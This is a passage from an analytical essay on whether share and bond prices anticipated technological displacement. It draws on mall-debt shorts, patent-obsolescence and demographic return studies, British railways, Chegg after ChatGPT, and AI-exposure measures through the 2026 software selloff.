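At most a quarter of the gain from betting against mall debt came before the pandemic, and online shopping accounted for only part of that. The index fell about 35 points from 100 to its low, but it was down only five to eight points at the start of 2020. *How Carl Icahn and others made a killing shorting malls* (The Real Deal, 2020) reported Icahn's argument that developers had built too many malls. Discount chains and retailers' debts had also done harm. A fund that had held the bet since early 2017 had paid about nine points in premiums by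 the start of 2020, more than the index had fallen, so all of its profit came from the pandemic.

Dan McNamara of MP, one of the short sellers, said that Covid had only sped up "what was inevitable", and his colleague Catie McKee called it the final straw for many struggling malls. The lockdowns also pushed more people to shop online, which partly supports their view. But it doesn't fit Eastview Mall near Rochester, New York, which was collateral for one of the largest loans in the index. Eastview had kept more than 90% of its space let since 2012 and replaced failed tenants quickly. It missed about $820,000 of mortgage payments in April 2020 because its shops had closed and some tenants had stopped paying rent. Across the landlords that one research firm tracked, rent collection fell from 85% of the usual amount in March to 51% in April.

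### What the loans lost

If the pandemic had only brought forward losses that were coming anyway, the BBB- bonds should have taken those losses later. Some malls did fail badly. Prizm Outlets, outside Las Vegas, sold at auction for just over $400,000, and its $62.2 million loan lost $74 million including fees and the loan servicer's costs, according to The Real Deal's *Mall short-sellers see a big payout from Nevada mall auction* (2021). Crossgates Mall in Albany, New York, ran into trouble just before its loans fell due in May 2023, when about $245 million was outstanding (Bloomberg Law, *Crossgates Mall Loans Linked to CMBX 6 Enter Special Servicing*, 2023). Academy Securities' *CMBS Credit Focus* puts the eventual loss at $97.9 million, or about 40%.

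These losses were rare in the BBB- slice, which Icahn had bet against, while the slices below it did very badly, according to The Promote's *Icahn Says “No Mas” on Big Mall Short*. The buyer of protection also doesn't control when a loss is recorded, and Icahn accused a servicer of holding back the sale of a Nevada shopping centre. In 2022, when many of the loans fell due, he lost $742 million on the bet, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tremendous' *Carl Icahn loses 740 million on bet against malls* (2023). He later abandoned the bet.

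Some of the damage was slow to appear. In August 2026, four of the 25 BBB- bonds were still missing meaningful amounts of interest, according to S&P Global's *CMBX Index Floating Payments* (2026). One is from the deal that holds $120 million of the Eastview loan. Bonds well senior to the BBB- bond in that deal were also short of interest, and the size of the BBB- payment suggests that write-offs had already reduced that bond by about 70%. S&P Global does not name the loans responsible, and they could include office loans, which have had their own troubles since 2020.

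As a forecast, the 2017 price fall was partly right about direction, since some mall loans did go bad and the weakest slices suffered. Its timing was poor. The index had recovered by 2019, before any large losses, so the early fall does not count towards a lead time. The fall to 65 in March 2020 looks too large for the BBB- slice. With about two and a half years of premiums still to pay, someone buying protection at that price needed ten or eleven of the 25 bonds to lose everything to break even, and nothing like that had happened by August 2026. Nobody can confidently attribute the losses to online shopping, because they came after a pandemic and, for the loans due in 2022 and 2023, a steep rise in interest rates.

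Clancy had called the bet "a very fair trade" before Covid, with a reasonable case on each side, and the later record mostly supports him. The 2019 price of the BBB- bonds was probably not badly wrong, but the cost of waiting would have kept it high even if it had been. At 3% a year, a fund that is ten years early pays 30% of the loan's value before it collects anything. Contracts like this are therefore a poor guide to what investors expect about distant displacement, as are software loans that fall due before AI could do the most damage.

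## Tests across many firms: ageing patents and foreseeable demand

Gas shares, the slump of 1973, taxi medallions and mall debt are well documented because their prices moved dramatically, which makes them a biased sample. Researchers can reduce the bias by choosing companies with a rule that ignores share prices, then checking how the shares performed. Economists have done this with patents and with birth records. Another study covers a famous boom, in British railways, but includes every operating railway with usable records.

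### Patents that other inventors stop citing

A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on. In *Technological Obsolescence*, the Yale economist Song Ma defines a company's technology base as all the patents it has ever cited, except its own. Ma then counts how often other firms' new patents cite that base each year. When the count falls, fewer inventors are building on the knowledge the company depends on.

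Suppose a company owned 20 patents in 2003, and these cited 350 earlier ones. If other firms cited the 350 a total of 1,000 times in 2003 and 900 times in 2005, the company's obsolescence over those two years is about 10%. If the citations had risen to 1,100, it would be about −10%. The formula is

obsolescence = −[ln(citations to the base now) − ln(citations to the same base some years ago)]

The list of 350 patents stays fixed, so the company cannot improve its score by filing new ones. Ma mostly compares citations five years apart, and over that period the average company's obsolescence is about 19%, or nearly 4% a year.

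Ma checked the measure on hard disks. As 3.5-inch drives replaced 5.25-inch drives around 1990, the obsolescence of two patents for the larger drives rose well above that of matching patents for the smaller ones. On average, a company's obsolescence also jumps after somebody else makes a breakthrough in a field where the company patents.

The sample covers listed American companies from 1986 to 2016 that received at least ten patents at some point. Ma compared companies in the same industry and year. When a company's obsolescence was one standard deviation higher, its profits grew by 2.9 percentage points less over the next five years, its capital stock by 5.1 points less and its workforce by 1.8 points less. It was hardly more likely to go bankrupt. The damage was much slower than the collapse of taxi medallions, which suggests that a new technology usually hurts an established business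 more slowly than in the famous cases.

Ma sorted about 850 companies each June by their obsolescence up to the previous December and followed their shares for a year. The 30% with the lowest obsolescence earned 0.89% a month more than Treasury bills, and the 30% with the highest earned 0.59% more. The gap is 3.7% a year, but the statistical evidence for it is weak.

The study's headline gap of about 7% a year is adjusted for known patterns in share returns. The most obsolescent companies tended to be cheap relative to their book value and to invest cautiously. Shares like that usually do well, but these did worse than expected, so the adjustment widens the gap. Ma tried several standard adjustments, which gave gaps of between 4.4% and 7.3%.

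If investors had fully allowed for the ageing technology, the shares of obsolescent companies would have been cheap enough in June to earn a normal return afterwards. Ma argues that investors expected too much profit, and analysts' forecasts support this. The more obsolescent a company was, the further its earnings per share fell short of what analysts had predicted. The effect was about 50% larger for forecasts two years ahead than for forecasts one year ahead. But obsolescence and the other variables in the test explain only 2 to 3% of the variation in analysts' errors.

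Investors might also have overpaid knowingly, because they enjoy long shots or take more risk when they are already losing money. Ma found that a model of such preferences explains only 5 to 10% of the gap.

Investors had taken some account of the ageing, since the most obsolescent companies were slightly cheaper relative to book value than the least obsolescent. But according to Ma's *Internet Appendix for Technological Obsolescence*, the shares of both groups had returned about 13% over an earlier eleven-month period, so there was no sign that investors were marking the obsolescent companies down.

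The appendix also reports tests that weaken the result. When Ma gives each company the same weight instead of weighting by market value, the unadjusted gap falls to about 2% a year. When Ma subtracts the return of each company's industry, the gap between the value-weighted groups shrinks to about 0.5% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But sorting companies within their industries leaves an adjusted gap of 3 to 4.5% a year. Much of the 7% therefore probably comes from investors being too optimistic about whole ageing industries, and a smaller part from misjudging companies within the same industry.

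Ma's test also starts late, because by the time a company counts as obsolescent, inventors have already been citing its technology base less for years. The result shows that prices reacted slowly to ageing that had already happened, but not whether any investors foresaw it. The test also leaves out businesses without patents, such as taxi owners, and stops in 2016, when few investors were yet sorting companies by their exposure to generative AI.

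### News about technological relatives

Earlier studies that Ma cites found that share prices respond readily when a company announces a new invention. Investors seem slower to react when the news concerns another company. In 2019, the accounting scholar Charles Lee and three co-authors reported that a company's shares tended to do well in the month after companies patenting in similar fields did well. Buying shares in companies whose technological peers had just done best, and shorting those whose peers had done worst, earned an abnormal return of 1.17% a month. The effect was stronger for companies that attracted less attention from investors.

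This is good evidence that technological news spreads slowly from one share price to another. It is weaker evidence about displacement, because the study measures related companies' shares rising and falling together, whereas displacement means that good news for one company is bad for another. A delay of a month is also short compared with the decades electric light took to replace gas.

### Births and the demand for toys

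Patents cannot show how far ahead investors look, because nobody knows in advance which technology will fade. Births are easier to use, because the number of children is public and a child born this year will need a school bus in about six years.

DellaVigna and Pollet, in *Demographics and Industry Returns*, used demographics to predict demand in 48 American industries between 1939 and 2003. They first projected the number of people of each age, using only information available at the time. These projections explain 84% of the variation in how fast each age group grew over the next five years, and 70% for the five years after that. They then multiplied the projections by each age group's spending on each product, taken from household surveys. In 1975, for example, the method predicted that demand over the next five years would grow by 2.7% a year for college textbooks, 2.1% for beer and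 wine, and 2% for nursing homes. It predicted growth of only 0.4% a year for toys and a decline of 0.9% a year for school textbooks, because few children had been born in the previous decade.

These changes affected profits. In the 20 industries most sensitive to age, one extra percentage point of yearly demand growth raised the return on shareholders' capital from about 11.1% to 13.8%, so a share price that did not reflect the births left out information about future profits.

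If investors look far enough ahead, a bus maker's shares should jump as soon as a large generation is born, and the births should not predict later returns. DellaVigna and Pollet found that births did predict later returns. One extra percentage point of yearly demand growth five to ten years ahead raised the industry's abnormal return over the next year by 8.9 points. Demand growth in the next five years had no reliable effect. When they tested each future year separately, demand four to eight years away predicted returns, most strongly at seven years.

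They explain this with a limited horizon. Suppose a large generation is born in 2004 and investors look five years ahead. In 2004, they consider demand only up to 2009 and see no reason to pay more for a bus maker. In 2005, they also consider 2010, when the children start school, and the shares rise. Only demand just entering the five-year horizon moves the price, because nearer demand is already priced in and investors haven't yet thought about later demand. Five years was also the longest period for which analysts forecast earnings.

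In the simplest version of their model, investors look h years ahead and assume an ordinary level of profitability for every later year. Then

expected abnormal return next year = ρʰ × (expected profitability in year h + 1 − ordinary profitability)

where ρ is a discount factor slightly below one. The effect is larger if investors assume instead that later years will resemble the last ones they can see, since one new year then changes their opinion of the whole future.

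Under this second version, a price might not reflect displacement until a few years before it happens. The business that earns 100 a year and is certain to lose all its earnings after 20 years is worth 982 today at a discount rate of 8%. Investors who look five years ahead and assume that everything later will resemble the last year in view would pay 1,250 for it until the end of year 16, when year 21 came into view. The price would then drop by almost three quarters, to 331, although earnings had not changed and the date of the loss had been certain from the beginning. The lead time would be four years. In a real market the drop would be more gradual, because some investors look further ahead than others.

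Gas shareholders in 1878, by contrast, sold at once because of a loss that was decades away. This is probably because newspapers were reporting on Edison's lamp, whereas nobody reports that there will be fewer ten-year-olds in seven years. The idea that investors have a limited horizon may fit their response to slow, dull facts better than their response to a frightening invention.

The estimate of 8.9 points is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1 point to 17, and it falls to 5.6 in data going back to 1939. The main test has 569 observations, but most of the variation comes from a few swings in births: the small generation of the 1930s, the baby boom, the baby bust and the recovery in the 1980s. There are too few of these swings to measure the horizon precisely.

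Differences between industries make the result more believable. A strategy of buying industries with good long-term demand prospects and shorting those with poor prospects earned about 6% a year after adjusting for risk. It earned more than 8% in industries with a few large companies and almost nothing in industries with many small ones. This pattern fits the idea that new competitors quickly take the extra profit where entry is easy.

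Even so, births are unusually easy to forecast. Nobody knows when a new technology will take over an industry's work, so investors who wait for better information are not necessarily inattentive. DellaVigna and Pollet did not test how investors price events whose timing is uncertain.

### What managers do with the same facts

Company managers may look further ahead than shareholders. DellaVigna and Pollet (2009), in *Capital Budgeting vs. Market Timing*, used the same demand forecasts to predict when companies issue new shares. Companies issued more shares when demand was forecast to grow within five years, presumably because they needed money to expand. They issued fewer when the growth was five to ten years away, which makes sense if managers knew about it and thought their shares were underpriced.

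The same reasoning applies to bad news. Managers who expect demand to fall in seven years, and whose shareholders have not noticed, have a reason to issue shares now. Heavy share issues by a threatened company could therefore be a sign of trouble that its share price does not reflect, much like medallion lenders' loan sales before the crash.

The evidence for this is indirect, however. Industries with strong demand forecast for the distant future may have been riskier in some way the tests missed. If so, investors would have required a higher return, making shares an expensive way to raise money, and managers would have issued fewer of them even if they knew no more than anyone else. The results for borrowing might have helped settle the question, but they were too imprecise to use.

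### British railways, 1843 to 1850

Railway investors in the 1840s had a harder forecasting problem than predicting demand from the number of children. Gareth Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, collected weekly share prices and dividends for the railways operating in Britain at the start of the boom and for 22 large companies in other industries, including three canal companies. The index of railway shares rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,717 in August 1845 and had fallen to 734 by the end of 1850. Dividends rose from 4.4% of the shares' face value to 7.3% in July 1847, then fell to 2.9%.

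Prices peaked almost two years before dividends did, then fell 57%, close to the 60% fall in dividends. By the criteria used for the other cases, the fall in prices had the right direction, a short but real lead time and roughly the right size.

Campbell used the dividend yield, the yearly dividend divided by the share price, to measure how far ahead investors could see. A low yield means buyers are paying a lot for today's dividend, presumably because they expect it to grow. Campbell checked year by year whether it grew. The table restates the results for a company whose yield was a tenth lower than usual.

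| Year after the price | Change in that year's dividend growth | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| First | +8.6 points | Yes |
| Second | +2.1 points | Yes |
| Third | +0.6 points | No |
| Fourth | −3.8 points | Yes |
| Fifth | −2.2 points | Yes |
| Sixth | −0.2 points | No |

Investors forecast dividends well for one year and moderately well for two. In the fourth and fifth years, the companies they had paid most for tended to do worse.

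Campbell then tested whether railway shares were too expensive compared with other shares, using a separate regression for each of the 417 weeks to compare the yields of about 42 companies, allowing for size and risk. Railways looked overpriced in 80 weeks, mostly in 1844 and 1845. After allowing for actual dividend growth over the next two years, they did not look overpriced in any week. After allowing for six years of growth, they looked overpriced in 41 weeks. Campbell concludes that investors were short-sighted but otherwise rational, because they priced railways consistently with other shares, based on a forecast that was right for about two years.

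The weekly results depend on how Campbell measures risk. If the market benchmark includes the railways, they look overpriced in only two weeks, even with no allowance for growth. With six years of growth, however, they still look overpriced in 34 weeks on the same benchmark. The regressions also use the dividends that companies later paid as a stand-in for what investors expected, and price lists cannot show whether investors expected those dividends.

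Investors' forecasts in 1845 were wrong partly because of bad luck, such as the potato blight and the financial crisis of 1847. Investors also had little history to go on, because most railways had been paying dividends for only a few years. But the more lasting cause was competition from new railways, which high share prices had encouraged people to promote. The length of track open rose from 2,057 miles in 1843 to 6,123 in 1850. The York and North Midland found that the lines Parliament had approved before the boom earned 7%, while those approved in 1845 earned 0.6% and those approved in 1846 less than 0.1%.

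Because railways were the new technology, Campbell's study tests whether investors foresaw that too many companies would rush into a promising industry. It does not test whether owners of canals or coaches foresaw their losses, and three canals are too few to test this.

### Risk, trading costs and luck

Any claim that investors made a mistake faces the joint hypothesis problem, since an unusual return may be fair compensation for a risk the researcher omitted. Risk could explain Ma's result only if companies with ageing technology were safer than companies with new technology. That is possible, because new technologies can fail together, and in Pástor and Veronesi's model their risk spreads through the whole economy once many firms adopt them. But risk does not explain why analysts were too optimistic about the companies with ageing technology. The result for births is harder to explain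 by risk, because the risk would have to be tied to demand growth about seven years away and not to growth next year. DellaVigna and Pollet still say they cannot rule out a risk explanation.

Trading costs matter less for Ma's strategy than for many others, because it trades only once a year. The return gap is also larger when big companies are given more weight, and their shares are usually the cheapest to trade and borrow. The strategy based on technological relatives changes its holdings every month, so costs would take more of its 1.17% return.

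It is also unclear whether investors could have used Ma's measure at the time. Ma says it relies only on public information, but the formal definition in the appendix dates a citation by the year the citing patent was filed, and the patent office may take years to grant it. An investor sorting companies in June might therefore have seen only some of the citations. This would weaken the claim that investors overlooked available facts, but it would not change the finding that prices were too high.

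Luck is a bigger worry, because researchers have tested hundreds of ways to predict share returns and some will appear to work by chance. In 2016, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff re-examined 97 published predictors. Returns from trading on them were on average 26% lower after the period covered by the original studies, and 58% lower after publication. The 26% drop is a rough upper limit on the part due to luck. The rest of the decline probably came from investors who read the research and traded on it.

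If Ma's 7% a year shrank by 58%, about 3% would remain. Ma's return data end soon after 2016, and DellaVigna and Pollet's end in 2003, four years before they published. Their estimate of a four-to-eight-year horizon therefore describes investors who had not yet read their paper.

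## Chegg and other exposed shares after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

Most tests across many firms cover periods that end before generative AI arrived. Chegg, an American company that sold students a monthly subscription to textbook solutions and homework answers, is an early case in which investors' judgment of generative AI can be compared with what happened afterward. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, students got a free tool that answered many of the same questions.

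### Before and after the company's own report

Chegg's shares had lost most of their value before ChatGPT's release. They peaked above $110 in early 2021, when students were studying at home, and lost about half their value in one day that November, after the company reported that fewer students were enrolling. They were at about $30 on the day ChatGPT was released.

By the end of January 2023, Chegg's shares had fallen about 30% since ChatGPT's release, to about $21, while the S&P 500 was almost unchanged. This drop looks more like foresight than any other part of the record, because Chegg had not yet reported any effect from ChatGPT. In February the company forecast lower revenue for the year, and the shares fell again. They closed at $17.60 on 1 May.

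On the evening of 1 May 2023, Chegg's management told investors that student interest in ChatGPT had jumped in March and was now slowing new sign-ups. The shares closed at $9.08 on 2 May, down 48%. *Boardwalk Empire* (2024), a review of generative AI's economic effects, cites a fall of more than 40% in Chegg's shares as one of them.

Investors were partly forecasting and partly reacting. Chegg's revenue in the first quarter of 2023 was only 7% lower than a year earlier, so a 48% fall in its share price made sense only if they expected much worse to come. But they did not mark the shares down that far until the company itself provided evidence, although anyone could have tested ChatGPT on homework questions five months earlier. Their caution was understandable, since the first version of ChatGPT often got mathematics wrong and nobody knew how quickly it would improve.

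Chegg's third-quarter revenue was $165 million in 2022, $158 million in 2023, $137 million in 2024 and $78 million in 2025. Chegg attributed the 2025 drop to fewer visits to its website, which reduced subscribers and advertising. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was $46 million, and the homework business shrank from $60 million to $30 million in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). The chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said AI had "hit our business hard".

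Between June 2024 and October 2025, Chegg announced four rounds of job cuts, of 441, 319, 248 and 388. The last round removed 45% of the remaining staff, which implies that Chegg's workforce fell from about 1,900 before the cuts to fewer than 500.

Chegg's shares closed at $1.01 on 30 June 2026, according to FinancialContent's *Chegg, Inc. Common Stock (NYSE:CHGG) Stock Quote* (2026). They were $0.68 on 3 November, when the company was worth $74 million, according to StockStory's *Chegg’s (NYSE:CHGG) Q3 2026* (2026). Chegg held $44 million in cash and investments and had repaid its convertible debt, so buyers valued the business itself at about $30 million, less than one quarter's revenue. Chegg now describes itself as an employability company that helps people find internships and jobs.

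### Grading the fall

The fall in Chegg's share price correctly forecast the direction of its revenue. The lead time is harder to state, because revenue was already shrinking at an annual rate of about 4% before ChatGPT. The shares fell about two years before revenue collapsed in 2025, a far better lead than the medallion market gave.

The fall was much too small. Chegg paid no dividends, so a buyer on 2 May 2023 who knew the shares would be worth $0.68 three and a half years later and wanted a return of 8% a year would have paid about $0.52 a share. The market price was 17 times that. Chegg's shareholders underreacted to a technology that their customers could already use, unlike gas shareholders in 1878, who overreacted to one that took decades to arrive.

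A fairer test allows for what investors could not know. Suppose Chegg was going to be worth either $30 a share, its price before ChatGPT, or 50 cents. The price of $17.60 before the company's statement then implies a 58% chance of the good outcome, and the price of $9.08 after it implies 29%. On that reading, the statement halved the implied chance of survival in a day, and 29% was a defensible guess for a company that still had about five million subscribers.

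AI was the main cause of Chegg's decline, though not only through ChatGPT. In February 2025 Chegg sued Google, alleging that the AI summaries above its search results kept students from clicking through to Chegg's pages. Students' return to classrooms does not explain why a decline of 4% a year became one of 40%. Still, Chegg's growth had stopped before ChatGPT existed, and managers of a failing company have a reason to blame a technology rather than themselves.

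### Scoring a company by its workers' tasks

Like the other famous cases, Chegg is a poor guide to companies in general. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) scored every listed American company they could, based on its workers' tasks.

They started from O*NET, an American database that describes occupations as lists of tasks, about 22 per occupation and 19,265 in all. They gave each task to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, and asked whether a worker could finish it in half the time or less, at the same quality. There were four possible answers:

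| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E0 | No, for example because the task is physical |
| E1 | Yes, with an ordinary chatbot |
| E2 | Yes, but only with extra software, such as access to the company's own data |
| E3 | Yes, but only if the model can also handle images |

An occupation's exposure depends on the share of its tasks that qualify. A company's exposure is the average exposure of its occupations, weighted by the number of staff in each. The economists estimated those numbers from millions of public profiles on sites such as LinkedIn. If half of a company's staff are in an occupation with 40% exposure and half are in one with 10%, the company's exposure is 25%.

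Mirova's *Generative AI and Firm Values*, a summary of a later version, reports that 14% of tasks were directly exposed and 22% indirectly. The average score across 2,518 companies was 35.4%. In the version by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), white-collar work scored 40%, compared with 9% for manual and service work. Better-paid occupations tended to score higher. IBM scored highest among the largest companies.

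The economists then sorted companies into five groups by score and compared the shares of the highest and lowest groups from 30 November to 14 December 2022. The most exposed companies' shares returned about 0.45% a day more, or about 5% over the two weeks. Adjusting for five known patterns in share returns reduces the gap to 0.35% a day. The cumulative gap grew to more than 9% by the end of March 2023. In a talk, the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), Schubert reported that it widened again when OpenAI released GPT-4 that month.

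The window was only two weeks long and included other news. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the head of the Federal Reserve signalled smaller interest-rate rises and the S&P 500 rose 3%. Office-based companies may have gained more than others from that, for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Eisfeldt and colleagues address this concern fairly well, because they still found the gap when they compared companies within the same industry and when they excluded technology companies. They also found no sign of a gap opening before the release or closing soon afterwards.

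### Lower costs or lost customers

The result is surprising because investors bid up companies whose work ChatGPT could do, but within months they halved Chegg's value because ChatGPT could do its work.

Eisfeldt and colleagues attribute the gain to lower labour costs. They distinguish an occupation's core tasks, such as correcting text in proofreading, from its supplemental ones, such as writing up meeting notes. An employer may need fewer people if AI can do the core tasks, but if it can do only the supplemental ones, workers have more time for the rest of the job and may become more valuable.

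The hiring data fit this account. After ChatGPT's release, occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher had 8% fewer job postings and 0.6% lower hourly wages. These effects were 66% and 97% larger, respectively, when all the exposure came from core tasks. The effect on share prices was also 75% larger for core exposure. Dessaint (2025), an economist who discussed the paper at a conference, points out that analysts raised their earnings forecasts for exposed companies but not their sales forecasts, as expected if labour became cheaper.

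The score, however, does not measure whether customers will keep paying for the work. A company with revenue of 100, a wage bill of 60, other costs of 20 and the average exposure of 35.4% would save 10.6 if every exposed task took half the time and it cut its wage bill to match. The table shows its profit if customers leave to use the same AI themselves, assuming that wages shrink with sales and other costs do not.

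| | Before AI | All customers stay | 21% leave | 60% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 79 | 40 |
| Wages | 60 | 49 | 39 | 20 |
| Other costs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Profit | 20 | 31 | 20 | 0 |

The company has the same score in all of these futures, but its profit can rise by half or disappear. Competition can also remove the gain even if no customers leave. If rivals save the same 10.6 and all of them cut prices by that much, profit goes back to 20.

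The 2023 version found some signs of lost customers. Finance and transport companies lost value after ChatGPT's release, and in property and leasing, more exposed companies did significantly worse than less exposed ones. Eisfeldt and colleagues suggest that investors expected new companies to displace existing ones there. The effect of exposure was larger and more positive for companies with large amounts of their own data, which a newcomer cannot easily copy.

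A high score therefore predicts that AI will change a company, but not whether its owners will gain. The scores have predicted change well. Schubert reports that by the end of 2024, companies with high scores were much more likely to ask for generative AI skills in job advertisements. Their profits rose slightly more than other companies', though most of the expected gain was still in analysts' forecasts of long-term growth.

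Investors can also change their minds about which effect will be larger. Shares of publishing, information and computing companies were among those that gained in December 2022, but software shares fell sharply in 2026 because investors feared that customers would use AI instead of software. If they were right in 2026, the 2022 gains predicted the wrong direction for part of the market.

### Letting share prices choose the winners

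*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, June 2026, revised September 2026) takes a different approach that does not require deciding in advance who gains. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The data cover 380 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 2% of the world's AI use at current rates.

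They combine the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one index of AI use. Then, for each company, they fit this line to the latest 13 weeks:

share return = α + β(AI) × growth in AI use + β(market) × market return

Shares in a company with a positive AI beta tend to rise in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast. Shares in a company with a negative AI beta tend to fall in those weeks, as one would expect if AI is displacing the company. For each week, Borri and colleagues sorted about 3,400 American companies into five groups by AI beta and recorded their returns over the following week.

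Over 108 weeks from March 2024, shares with the highest AI betas beat those with the lowest by 0.60% a week, or about 31% a year. The gap was 0.29% a week when every company counted equally, so large companies account for much of it. It was 0.34% in weeks without a major model release. The gap was 0.10% in developed markets outside the United States and too small to distinguish from zero in emerging markets.

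The gap may simply reflect the boom in chip shares. When Borri and colleagues control for the returns of semiconductor companies, it falls to 0.35% a week, and after a further adjustment for standard return patterns it is no longer statistically significant. Other checks, including one that controls for the returns of funds that hold AI shares, reduce it less. Each AI beta is also estimated from only 13 observations, so many companies are probably in the wrong group by chance.

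Borri and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. It may be a risk premium on shares that depend on AI, or investors may have been learning, week by week, which companies' profits AI would raise or destroy. The second explanation is more plausible for most of the gap, because 31% a year is several times what investors have historically earned for bearing the risk of the whole stock market. If investors were learning in this way, prices at the start of 2024 were a poor forecast.

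After adjustment for standard patterns, more than half of the gap comes from the companies with the lowest AI betas, which did about 0.3% a week worse than those patterns predict. This resembles Ma's finding that investors were slow to mark down companies with ageing technology, though Borri and colleagues' sample covers barely two years.

Their AI betas are only weakly related to task-based scores, which explain less than 2% of the variation between occupations in the exposure that share prices imply. Occupations heavy in analysis, which Eisfeldt and colleagues rank among the most exposed, tend to be in companies with lower AI betas, while those heavy in persuasion and communication tend to be in companies with higher ones. Retailers have the highest betas. Using the two measures to identify companies threatened by AI would produce very different lists.

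*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (published November 2026) measured companies' AI betas on 26 September 2025 and found that those with higher betas then raised their capital spending faster, but not their research spending. This suggests that a high beta partly identifies companies that are investing heavily and is little guide to which ones are losing customers.

### Do investors charge for AI risk?

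*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) studies news about AI's harms rather than its use. Economists call a risk "priced" if shares that are sensitive to it earn a different average return from other shares.

Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and some form of risk. A statistical model grouped them into 18 topics, and Shen matched 14 of these to a standard classification of AI risks. This produced four daily measures of news, covering privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm (including job losses). Shen then estimated how each company's shares responded to unexpected changes in each measure, and tested whether that response predicted the next month's returns.

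Only the misinformation measure did so consistently. After adjustment for known patterns, shares that responded most positively to it beat those that responded most negatively by 0.49% to 0.57% a month. Despite its name, the measure rises mostly on news of AI laws and government policy. Shen suggests that such news makes the rules clearer, and that investors want a higher return on shares that do badly when the rules are unclear.

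This explanation came after the result, and the evidence behind it is fragile. Before the adjustments, the gap in returns was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference in sensitivity to the news between the top and bottom groups of companies also shrank by about 95% in the month after Shen formed the groups, so investors could not easily have known which shares carried the risk.

The measure that includes job losses did not predict returns in any of Shen's 30 main regressions. It mixes stories about redundancies with stories about data centres' demand for electricity. These may be good news for some companies and bad news for others, so their effects on returns could cancel out.

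Even a clean measure of displacement news would not show how much displacement investors expect. Later returns reflect only the compensation investors demand for risk and the news that surprises them, not losses already in the price. Shen's result is therefore consistent with investors expecting a great deal of displacement or none.

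## Software shares and software loans in 2026

Software shares lost about 30% of their value between October 2025 and April 2026, as investors feared that AI would do the work companies buy software for. By mid-October 2026 the shares had regained nearly all of it. The prices of loans to software companies also fell early in the year and briefly recovered, but then fell again, and by late November the loans yielded more than 13%. Shares and loans both depend on software companies' earnings, yet their prices now seem to imply different futures for those companies.

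### From the plug-ins to the April low

Many software companies charge by the "seat", meaning for each employee who uses the program. If an AI agent does the work of several employees, a customer needs fewer seats even if it likes the software. AI also makes it cheaper for a rival to write a competing program. Investors had these worries before 2026. *AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026) shows that software shares were much more expensive relative to company results than other technology shares at the end of 2021. This premium shrank after ChatGPT's release and had become a discount by the end of 2025.

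On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. One of them reviewed contracts, tracked compliance and sorted non-disclosure agreements, according to Goodman, in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. Others handled sales, marketing and data analysis. The worst falls came on Tuesday 3 February, as Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reported:

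| Company | Main business | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal database Westlaw, news | Nearly 18% during the day |
| RELX | Legal database LexisNexis | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal analytics | About 13% |
| Omnicom | Advertising | 11.2% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |
| Morningstar | Investment research | 9% |

The S&P 500 lost only 0.84% that day, so almost all of each fall was an abnormal return. Salesforce, Adobe and DocuSign, which sell ordinary business software, lost between 7% and 11%. The companies that fell furthest mostly sold legal and financial information, and investors had expected them to gain from AI. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that owning a lot of data had made exposed companies' shares do better in December 2022. Thomson Reuters owns one of the best-known legal databases, and its shares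 had lost almost half their value since the start of 2025.

The plug-ins had been public for a full trading day before the worst of the selling. Investors may have needed time to work out what the plug-ins did, or they may have sold because others were selling. One portfolio manager told Reuters that the market sometimes "shoots first and asks questions later". Most of the companies recovered part of their losses on the Wednesday, according to *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026). Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) reported that on the Thursday, Anthropic released a version of Claude for financial analysis and financial-services shares fell. According to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*, the S&P 500's software and services companies lost $830 billion over six losing days.

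Analysts disagreed about the threat from the start. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush told Zahn that the tool would not lead big companies to leave their software suppliers, because their processes depend on the products they already use. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank had written the previous October that picking AI's long-term winners and losers so early was "close to pure guesswork".

Software shares reached their low in April. *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) gives prices for IGV, a large fund that holds software shares. The figures imply a price of about $78.70 on 13 April, which was 26% below the start of the year and 30% below mid-October 2025, so the fund fell at least 30% from its highest price.

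Share prices can fall that far even if investors don't expect software companies to disappear soon. At a discount rate of 8%, a business whose earnings grow by 4% a year forever is worth 25 times next year's earnings. If buyers lower their growth forecast to about 2.6%, the price falls by about a quarter. It would fall by about the same amount if they kept the 4% forecast but became certain that the business would close in 36 years.

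### An event study of AI announcements

Reporters linked the falls to Anthropic's releases because of their dates. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, tested a related link more formally, using Anthropic's publicity about modernising old code. Many banks and insurers still run programs written in COBOL, a decades-old programming language. If AI can rewrite those programs cheaply, the consultants and suppliers paid to maintain them should lose income, and the banks should save money.

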